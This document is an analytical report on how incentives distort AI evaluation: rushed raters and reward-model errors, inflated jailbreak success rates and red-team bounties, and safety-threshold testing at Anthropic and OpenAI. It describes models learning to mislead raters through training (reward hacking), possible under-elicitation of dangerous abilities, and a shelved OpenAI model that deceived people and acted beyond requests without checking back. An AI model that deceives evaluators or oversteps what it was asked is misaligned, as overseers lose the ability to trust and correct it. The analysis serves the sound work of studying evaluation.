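Accounts of hurried rating at Google's contractors go back to at least 2023, when raters were checking answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters had only minutes for some tasks, and their guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug.

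In late 2024 Google changed a rule that had encouraged raters to skip specialised questions they weren't qualified to judge. Android Authority reported that they now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. A Google spokesperson replied that raters perform many kinds of task across the company's products. Some of these, such as judging style or layout, take no expertise in the subject. But the change removed a safe way for raters to decline work they couldn't do well.

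In 2025, data workers described growing time pressure. The campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, the union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those surveyed, 69 per cent had a target time for each task, and more than half of these thought it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60 per cent sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because of the target.

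One rater at Telus, another of Google's contractors, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. A rater employed through the staffing firm Digitive recalled a manager of Google rating projects warning the team: "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The manager explained that the contractor had not yet won the project. *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann's retelling of a Guardian investigation, includes another rater's account of pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

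The survey's percentages may not be typical. It reached people through social media and workers' networks, where those with complaints were probably more likely to respond, and the respondents worked for 28 contractors. The individual accounts are more useful because they describe how raters were timed, lost pay for exceeding the limit, and checked less as a result. These accounts are good evidence of pressure and changed behaviour, but they can't establish how much worse the ratings became, because nobody compared their accuracy before and after the targets tightened.

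Only 14 per cent of the workers surveyed said their employer had fully explained what they needed to achieve to stay in good standing. A former worker on the Outlier platform said managers discouraged appeals against unfair marks and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks.

GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was the employer and responsible for working conditions. That reply addresses legal responsibility, but not whether short task times harm the ratings Google receives. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

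A Telus rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the job involved comparing the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm. If engineers use such comparisons to choose a version, bad ratings can still affect search indirectly by leading them to choose the wrong one. Fraizer also reports that some GlobalLogic staff rewrote AI answers and drafted instructions used to train Google's products. Google's statement was about "quality raters", so it may be accurate for them but not for these other workers.

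### From bad ratings to a worse model

Developers commonly use ratings to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Errors in the ratings can therefore affect answers to questions that no rater saw.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) represents a careless rater as someone who judges some items properly and tosses a coin for the rest. Half of the coin tosses will happen to give the right answer, so

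share of labels reversed = share of items judged carelessly ÷ 2

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu randomly reversed between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels in a public set of human preferences, then trained a small and a larger reward model on the results. The average gap between a model's scores for the better and the worse answer halved when 16 per cent of the labels were reversed for the small model, and 33 per cent for the larger one. If careless raters choose by coin toss, about half of their careless labels are wrong, so they would have to be careless on about a third of items to do that much damage to the small model, and about two-thirds for the larger one.

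So random carelessness has to be widespread before it ruins a reward model, but it is easy to miss. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 points. Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half the labels reversed chose no better than chance, because such labels contain no information. But the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

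Errors on close comparisons do more harm than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels where the two answers were closest in quality, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. Rushed raters probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, because those take the longest to judge.

When raters compare two models, shortcuts they share are worse than random errors. Suppose careful raters prefer model A's answer 60 per cent of the time, but model B writes the longer answer 80 per cent of the time. If raters toss a coin for a third of the items, A's share falls to 57 per cent and A still wins. If they instead choose the longer answer for that third, A's share falls to 47 per cent and B wins.

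A model can also learn to exploit raters' weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct. People also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after the training. This is a form of reward hacking rather than evidence for Campbell's law, but a rater with five minutes to check an answer is presumably easier to mislead than one with an hour.

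### What makes ratings better

Paying by the hour removes the direct reward for rushing, but it costs more. At $15 an hour, two careful minutes cost 50 cents, so a client who had been paying 20 cents an item would get 40 careful ratings for the price of 100 rushed ones. Hourly pay also doesn't prevent fatigue, even when combined with training and audits, as the drift among Bing's judges shows.

Bonuses have a mixed record. *Counting on Consensus* concludes that paying for performance can improve accuracy, depending on how hard the task is and how clearly the client defines good work. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) cautions that a larger bonus may not produce better work. The rules for earning a bonus also matter. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), people who completed office tasks could earn a bonus for speed, but only if an expert passed their first submission. Anyone who failed had to correct the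 work and received no points towards the bonus for that task, so rushing risked taking longer and earning less. This rule is better suited to tasks that an expert can mark than to matters of taste.

The evidence for training is clearer. *Counting on Consensus* reports that novices become more consistent with structured feedback, well-chosen examples and practice. Many workers in the American survey lacked this kind of training, and 36 per cent described their training as ineffective.

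Clients can also ask raters to justify their choices, which *Cheap IR Evaluation* lists among the methods that have improved judgements of search results. But a written reason doesn't prove that the rater thought carefully. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. The participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and the reasons they wrote for the swapped answers were about as long as their other reasons and took about as much time to write. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, which made the swaps harder to spot.

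Having several people rate the same item reduces random mistakes. If three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. The gain disappears if all three follow the same shortcut or ask the same chatbot.

Clients can also discard doubtful ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of missing answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. It then tested its models only on comparisons where people had called one answer "much better", because weaker preferences had proved inconsistent. This gives a cleaner test but leaves out the close comparisons, where Wu found that errors harm training most.

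## Red-teamers paid or ranked by successful attacks

Red-teamers, unlike raters, work for people who want them to find failures, such as a model revealing private data. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws". Finding one new flaw may be worth more than repeating an old attack a thousand times, but it is much easier to count successful attacks than to judge how valuable each one is.

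Organizations count red-teamers' work in different ways. Companies have paid red-teamers by the conversation and asked them to rate their own success. Competitions give points or money for successful attacks, and bounties pay for each report that the judges accept. Research papers usually give an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, that count as successful. Many people use these counts as safety scores, although Microsoft's red-teamers warned after testing 100 products that their work "is not safety benchmarking" (Bullwinkel et al., 2024, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*).

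### The same weakness at 2 per cent and 64 per cent

Suppose an attack works 2 per cent of the time on any forbidden request. If researchers allow K independent tries and count the request as a success when any of them works, the success rate is

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>K</sup>

The attack success rate is 2 per cent with one try and 64 per cent with 50. Two papers can therefore both be right about the same weakness if one reports the first figure, for someone who asks once, and the other reports the second, for a persistent attacker.

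A reader can't safely convert between the success rate for one try and the rate after 50 tries. If an attack always works on 2 per cent of requests and never works on the rest, the rate after 50 tries is still 2 per cent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable things, which usually means using the same kinds of request, number of tries and definition of success. The test requests and the judge must also measure those things accurately.

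One published comparison of attack methods reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new method and 31 per cent for an older one, but it gave the new method far more chances. The new method's result was chosen from 392 answers to each request, while the older method had a single answer. Even a method that works 1 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. The new method may still be better, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

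Sending a plain request repeatedly can also work about as well as an elaborate attack. An earlier study compared 17 attack methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request, but sent the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times to one of the safest models in that study and succeeded with 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 methods reached 88 per cent on this model, and most were below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate.

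Some of the "forbidden" requests in that study were also easy targets, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten political requests.

The judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models:

measured rate = (true successes caught × true rate) + (failures wrongly passed × (1 − true rate))

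Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models actually succeed. On model A, the judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of the successes but wrongly counts 30 per cent of the failures as successes. On model B, those figures are 76 and 16 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both models, but its labels give success rates of 60 per cent for A and 46 per cent for B.

### Counting every answer that isn't a refusal

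By early 2024 many papers were announcing attacks with success rates near 100 per cent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a more modest claim, of 43 per cent against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many researchers had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues instead scored each answer by its usefulness to an attacker:

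score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two scores range from 0 to 1, so a rambling answer scores only slightly higher than a refusal.

Five people then rated 1,361 answers. Compared with their ratings, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 48 points on a 100-point scale and tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order. The new scoring method was off by about 1 point on average, as was HarmBench, another grader released around the same time. Souly and colleagues also found that attacks that got past a model's safety training tended to make its answers less competent, which a search for refusals can't detect.

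In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues still found the problem when they tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). The table gives the success rates for one family of attacks on all three models, and for plain requests sent 100 times each to Llama 2 only.

| What counted as success | One family of attacks | Plain requests, 100 tries each |
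|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 96.0% | 100% |
| A trained classifier's verdict | 62.7% | 80% |
| A specific and convincing answer | 2.7% | 50% |

This family of attacks ranked first of the eight under the first grader and eighth under the last. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only reworded the request.

The strictest grader was an AI model that nobody had validated for this task, so its figures aren't the true rates either. But when the researchers read the answers to the plain requests themselves, they put the success rate at about 42 per cent, fairly close to the grader's 50. A lenient grader had exaggerated a real danger. Testing with only one try per request had missed that danger on Llama 2, where all three graders found no successes.

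A high success rate makes a new attack look important, so researchers have a reason to prefer lenient grading. This is only an inference from incentives, because neither study observed anyone choosing a grader for this reason. Researchers may also search for refusal phrases because it is quick and easy, and Souly and colleagues blamed the lack of a good standard test.

### Many copies or one discovery

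*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) provides some direct evidence of how payment changes what red-teamers do. The study collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 workers. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not the attacks succeeded. Some repeatedly reused one sentence, changing only a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues attributed this to workers completing more tasks per hour to earn more, but they didn't say how many workers did it.

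Those workers rated their own success at about 35 per cent on average, and had no financial reason to exaggerate it. Even so, people disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the attacker had a kappa of only 0.32.

A bounty at the 2024 DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, is better evidence because the organisers changed the rules partway through. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges wanted proof of systematic failure, but many participants submitted single examples. So on the first day the judges introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting example and a $500 bounty for a systematic flaw.

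Ten examples, at $50 each, now paid as much as one systematic flaw, and the small bounty "opened the floodgates" to attacks that participants could mass-produce. By the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for attacks on the model's safeguards. One security engineer who had relied on such attacks was frustrated, but went on to demonstrate broader failures and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. The engineer changed approach when the rules changed, although the judges' advice also helped. McGregor and colleagues thought the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments, so paying for mass-produced attacks had some value.

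More examples can also improve a report. In an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner of the prize for best single submission describes finding eight prompts that made OLMo invent legal information. The judges wanted 20 before they would consider a large bounty, so the winner wrote 12 more that were similar. The 20 examples would have added little as separate claims, but together they supported a single claim and led OLMo's developer to warn users against relying on the model for professional advice.

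### Easy points at DEF CON

The previous year's DEF CON exercise had awarded points instead of money, though the top three participants each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. The 2,244 participants each had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Easier challenges earned 20 points and harder ones 50, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). Under that rule, a hard challenge is worth attempting only if it takes less than two and a half times as long as an easy one.

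The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 360 points from 18 accepted submissions for third place, an average of 20 points each. If every challenge was worth either 20 or 50 points, the third-place finisher won a prize without completing any of the hard, 50-point challenges, and the winner's 510 points from 21 submissions came from 18 easy challenges and three hard ones.

Participants held 1,668 conversations trying to make a model get arithmetic wrong, but only 275 trying to make it give false information about citizens' rights, which could keep someone from voting. Judges accepted 76 per cent of the arithmetic submissions, ITPro Today reported. This is consistent with people going for easy points, but doesn't prove that they did. The most popular challenge, extracting a hidden credit card number, may have been more fun, and a challenge also collects more conversations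 if people have to keep starting again.

The totals were also a poor measure of the models. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that judges disagreed over whether a model had failed when it said that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions. According to the organisers' later report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. A company could therefore have looked worse because it entered a less protected product.

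### Sixty-two thousand successes

Competitions have since grown. In March and April 2025 red-teamers made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times, according to the organiser, Gray Swan (2025). They tried to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behaviour from 22 models, which makes 968 combinations. Even if they succeeded at every combination, more than 98 per cent of the successes produced a behaviour that someone had already elicited from the same model.

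Repeated successes can still be useful, because two people can get the same result through different weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that the $171,800 in prizes rewarded total successes, speed and the first success against a target. People therefore had a reason to copy attacks to raise their totals and a reason to look for new ones to be first, but the published totals don't show how much either affected what they did.

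The overall success rate of 3.4 per cent is a poor measure of safety because it mixes experts with beginners and early guesses with polished attacks. It would fall if more beginners joined.

### When reporters invent the flaws

Ordinary software bounties are a warning of what happens when AI makes reports easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, had paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to The Stack. That is roughly $1,150 each. If one in 200 AI-written reports earned the average bounty, senders would make about $6 per report, and the maintainers would have to read 199 useless reports for every valid one.

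curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, first tried to keep the bounty and change the reporters' behaviour. LWN, a news site about free software, reported that he added a form asking whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. When he banned people, they could return with new accounts. The project ended the bounty in January 2026, explaining that it gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

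Money wasn't the only cause, since the bounty existed before the flood, which came only after AI had made text easy to produce. AI also helped honest reporters, and Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Reports to curl improved markedly from about March 2026, but AI models had become better at finding flaws by then, so the end of the bounty may not be the reason.

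Prizes and rankings have also tempted people to break rules on AI use in hacking competitions. The organisers of RitzSec, an online event, allowed limited use of AI but not challenges solved entirely by it. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that they banned roughly a hundred teams afterwards. The contestants were attacking ordinary software puzzles, so the case is evidence about competitors under pressure rather than about AI red-teaming.

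### Pressure to find little

A company's own red-teamers may face the opposite pressure, because each successful attack is bad news for their employer, especially if it could delay a release. Like the Washington police officers who recorded the crimes they were judged on, they can lower the count. They can do this without lying, by making fewer attempts, testing a narrower set of behaviours or defining success more strictly. If a weakness appears in 2 per cent of tries, a team that tries ten times has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The team would need about 150 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

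Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that most organisations have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings". They listed bad press among the drawbacks of releasing their own attacks, but released them anyway. CyberScoop reported that the White House had to get involved before companies would join the 2023 exercise, and that the final report would probably not compare their models. Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, said the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

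This is evidence that companies are reluctant to publicise flaws, but it doesn't show that their red-teamers avoid finding them. Companies also have a good reason to search thoroughly in private, since they would rather fix a weakness than read about it in the news. The claim that internal testers hold back is therefore inferred from their incentives, with no observed case to support it. An outsider who reads that a company's red team found nothing still needs to know how many attempts the team made and what it would have counted as a success.

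## Safety tests that decide whether a model is released

Several leading AI companies have safety policies that require extra precautions if a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, reach a set threshold. The companies test each new model and can go ahead with it if it falls below the threshold. Otherwise, the model may need stronger safeguards or a fuller safety argument, which may delay its release.

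Developers usually want high scores, which on a coding benchmark, for example, attract customers. A threshold on a test of weapons knowledge gives them a reason to want a low score, because a high one brings cost or delay. The temptation to lower the result is greatest when a model scores just above the threshold, where a small change would avoid all of that cost or delay. Police in Washington had the same reason to value a theft at $49 when the threshold was $50.

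Companies in other industries have given in to this kind of pressure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI safety tests, notes that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. AI companies also have reasons to be honest. A disaster would hurt them too, and a frightening test result can be good publicity because it suggests that the model is powerful.

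A company can get a model under a safety threshold by luck, just as it can move up a leaderboard by luck. Suppose a model must score below 50 per cent on a test of 100 questions to be released, and its true ability is 55 per cent. It will pass about 13 per cent of the time. If the company tries five fresh sets of questions and relies on the lowest score, the chance of passing rises to about a half.

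### Weak tests and rushed ones

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it tools, better instructions or more attempts. A company has a strong incentive to do this well when it wants a high score, but it can stop early when it wants a low one. A model might score 40 per cent on a weapons test with plain questions and 60 per cent with tools and several attempts. Both scores would be accurate, but only the higher one indicates what a determined criminal could get from the model.

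Outsiders often can't tell how hard a company tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues found that many companies' reports on their models leave out how they ran the tests, what the results were or how those results led to a judgement of danger. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators did a poor job of drawing it out, or that the model's safeguards made it refuse. Some companies have reported only results with the safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who got past them.

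These omissions would make it easy to hide a weak test, but they aren't evidence that anyone has weakened one to stay below a threshold. Only the incentive and opportunity for deliberate under-elicitation are established.

There is better evidence that safety tests are rushed. McCaslin and colleagues, citing press reports, describe company teams and outside evaluators testing models under intense time pressure, on schedules set by product launches. Evaluators who have a week may miss a set-up that a criminal would find in a year. But rushed evaluators also make mistakes that exaggerate a danger, and no published case shows that more time would have changed whether a model crossed a threshold.

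A company also has discretion over which test it uses and in what form. When OpenAI tested o3, it changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A change like this usually lowers scores. If a model can answer 40 per cent of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, it will score about 55 per cent, but without the options it will score 40. OpenAI said it wanted a harder and more realistic test, which is a good reason, since someone using a model to cause harm wouldn't have a list of possible answers to give it. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but complain that readers can't follow them unless the company documents them well.

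One standard, developed with 23 experts, is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. To meet it, a report should state what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were on and how evaluators elicited the model's abilities. It should also give human scores for comparison, the time allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. A company could do well on the checklist by describing a poor test thoroughly, because the checklist grades only the reporting.

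No public audit seems to have followed the 2025 comparison of model reports mentioned earlier, so it is unclear how well the reports published in 2026 meet the standard.

### Sixteen employees and one threshold

The best-documented case of people judging that awkward results didn't count comes from Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of its tests of whether a model could work independently had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes.

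The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen "unlikely" and the survey would have looked reassuring, though few people would accept that much risk of crossing a safety threshold.

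Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

This may be true, but Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers. If any of the other 11 people had misread the question in the opposite direction, their mistakes would have gone uncorrected. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five strongly, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

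One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence and expected Anthropic to correct the report. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one didn't answer.

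The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Employees read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the threshold, and in the key table they answered questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Because of its own experiments, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, especially with a model they have barely used.

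METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The survey was therefore a poor indicator that happened to support what METR considered the right answer. The way Anthropic handled the survey fits Campbell's law, but a small team that had a tight deadline and sincerely believed its model was limited might have done the same.

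### Just under a factor of two

By the summer, Anthropic had a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy that took effect in July. A model crosses the threshold when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
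- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing or other resources.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

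The public wording was compatible with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

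METR then examined the speed-up itself. Its staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures from this work. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

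| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same estimate under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The threshold of two is well inside METR's interval, so the benchmark scores alone can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's estimate of 1.9 would also fall to about 1.7 if the earlier rate of progress used for comparison were a tenth faster. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but called this very uncertain too.

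The estimate of 1.4 links this threshold to the earlier problem of training towards tests. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Training towards a benchmark can therefore affect safety judgements as well as marketing.

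Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, thought from reading the public assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

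The policy covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic applied its own rule before the evidence was conclusive. That counts against the idea that it would exploit every doubt. But if METR is right about July, the declaration came almost four months late. A company selling shares also has unusual incentives, because it can face legal penalties for misleading investors, and some investors will be pleased to hear that its research is speeding up.

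### What Anthropic withheld

METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is believable, because METR had seen data on how Anthropic trains its models and how much computing it uses for each stage, which any competitor would want. Slowing the spread of such methods may also be good for safety. However, Cotra describes the missing material as further evidence of a speed-up and of AI's part in it, so publishing it would probably have made it look clearer that the threshold had been crossed. Protecting commercial information and looking safe were both reasons to make the same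 redactions, and an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered.

METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Readers know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it means. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

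Safety reports can be published with less redaction than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it explicitly noted this. But it covered a different risk and may have needed fewer commercial secrets.

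Anthropic had also held back evidence from its August report on another danger, misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think the company monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

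Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed that October review but did neither. During its checks, the reviewers made minor changes to the wording and method after its comments, but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic also had a veto over METR's review of the February report and let it appear without redactions. It had allowed METR to mention that review publicly from the start, so people might have noticed if it had never been published.

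The August report also contained bad news that outsiders might never have discovered, and that a company interested only in favourable numbers would have left out. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company disclosed an 11-month gap in the software that screens requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also raised its risk ratings for two of the four dangers it assessed, including misalignment, which went from "very low" to "low".

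Outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that public evidence on the automation of AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Some secrecy about safety tests would be justified even if companies had no commercial rivals, because a detailed account of a weapons-related test could help someone build a weapon. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company give the details to an independent body and publish that body's statement about them.

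### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, after poor results in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also been willing to go beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them.

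GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up an improvement in an ability that customers pay for. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. It then promised to treat deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

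The cost was limited, however, because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before the cancellation, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Deception and unauthorised actions also harm a model's customers, who may then stop paying for it. This gives a company a commercial reason to fix these faults, but not to remove an ability to help with biological weapons, which most customers would never notice. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a safety test can stop a release, but weaker evidence about how a company would treat a dangerous ability in a model that its customers loved.

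The public is also more likely to hear about a cancelled model than about a borderline result that a company accepted, so one known cancellation doesn't indicate how many borderline results companies have accepted. In this case, OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

### Corruption or learning?

A company can also avoid crossing a threshold by rewriting it. In February 2026, Anthropic substantially changed its safety policy by dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risk was acceptable. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of complaints against the company, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argued that the company had made sacrifices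 for safety elsewhere, such as delaying its Mythos model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists two further revisions, to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

A company can have a legitimate reason to change a threshold. Companies set their early thresholds before anyone had seen the models, so some were bound to be badly chosen. Suppose a company must add safeguards if a model scores 50 per cent on a weapons test. Its new model scores 55, and the company replaces the test with a harder one, on which the model scores 30. If amateurs with ordinary textbooks also score 55 on the old test, that score was never a sign of unusual danger, and the company had good reason to replace the test. If the amateurs score 15, the old test was probably detecting a real risk.

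It also matters when a company changes a threshold, because a change made after testing a model may be a reaction to the result. This is why McCaslin and colleagues want each report to state what evidence would overturn its conclusions, and whether the company wrote this down beforehand. A company could also publish its results under both the old and new thresholds, so that readers could see whether the revision changed the verdict.

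The direction of the changes does not settle whether the revisions were honest. Companies may have been too cautious at first because they knew so little, in which case honest learning would mostly loosen the thresholds. If honest revisions were instead equally likely to be stricter or looser, five looser ones in a row would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

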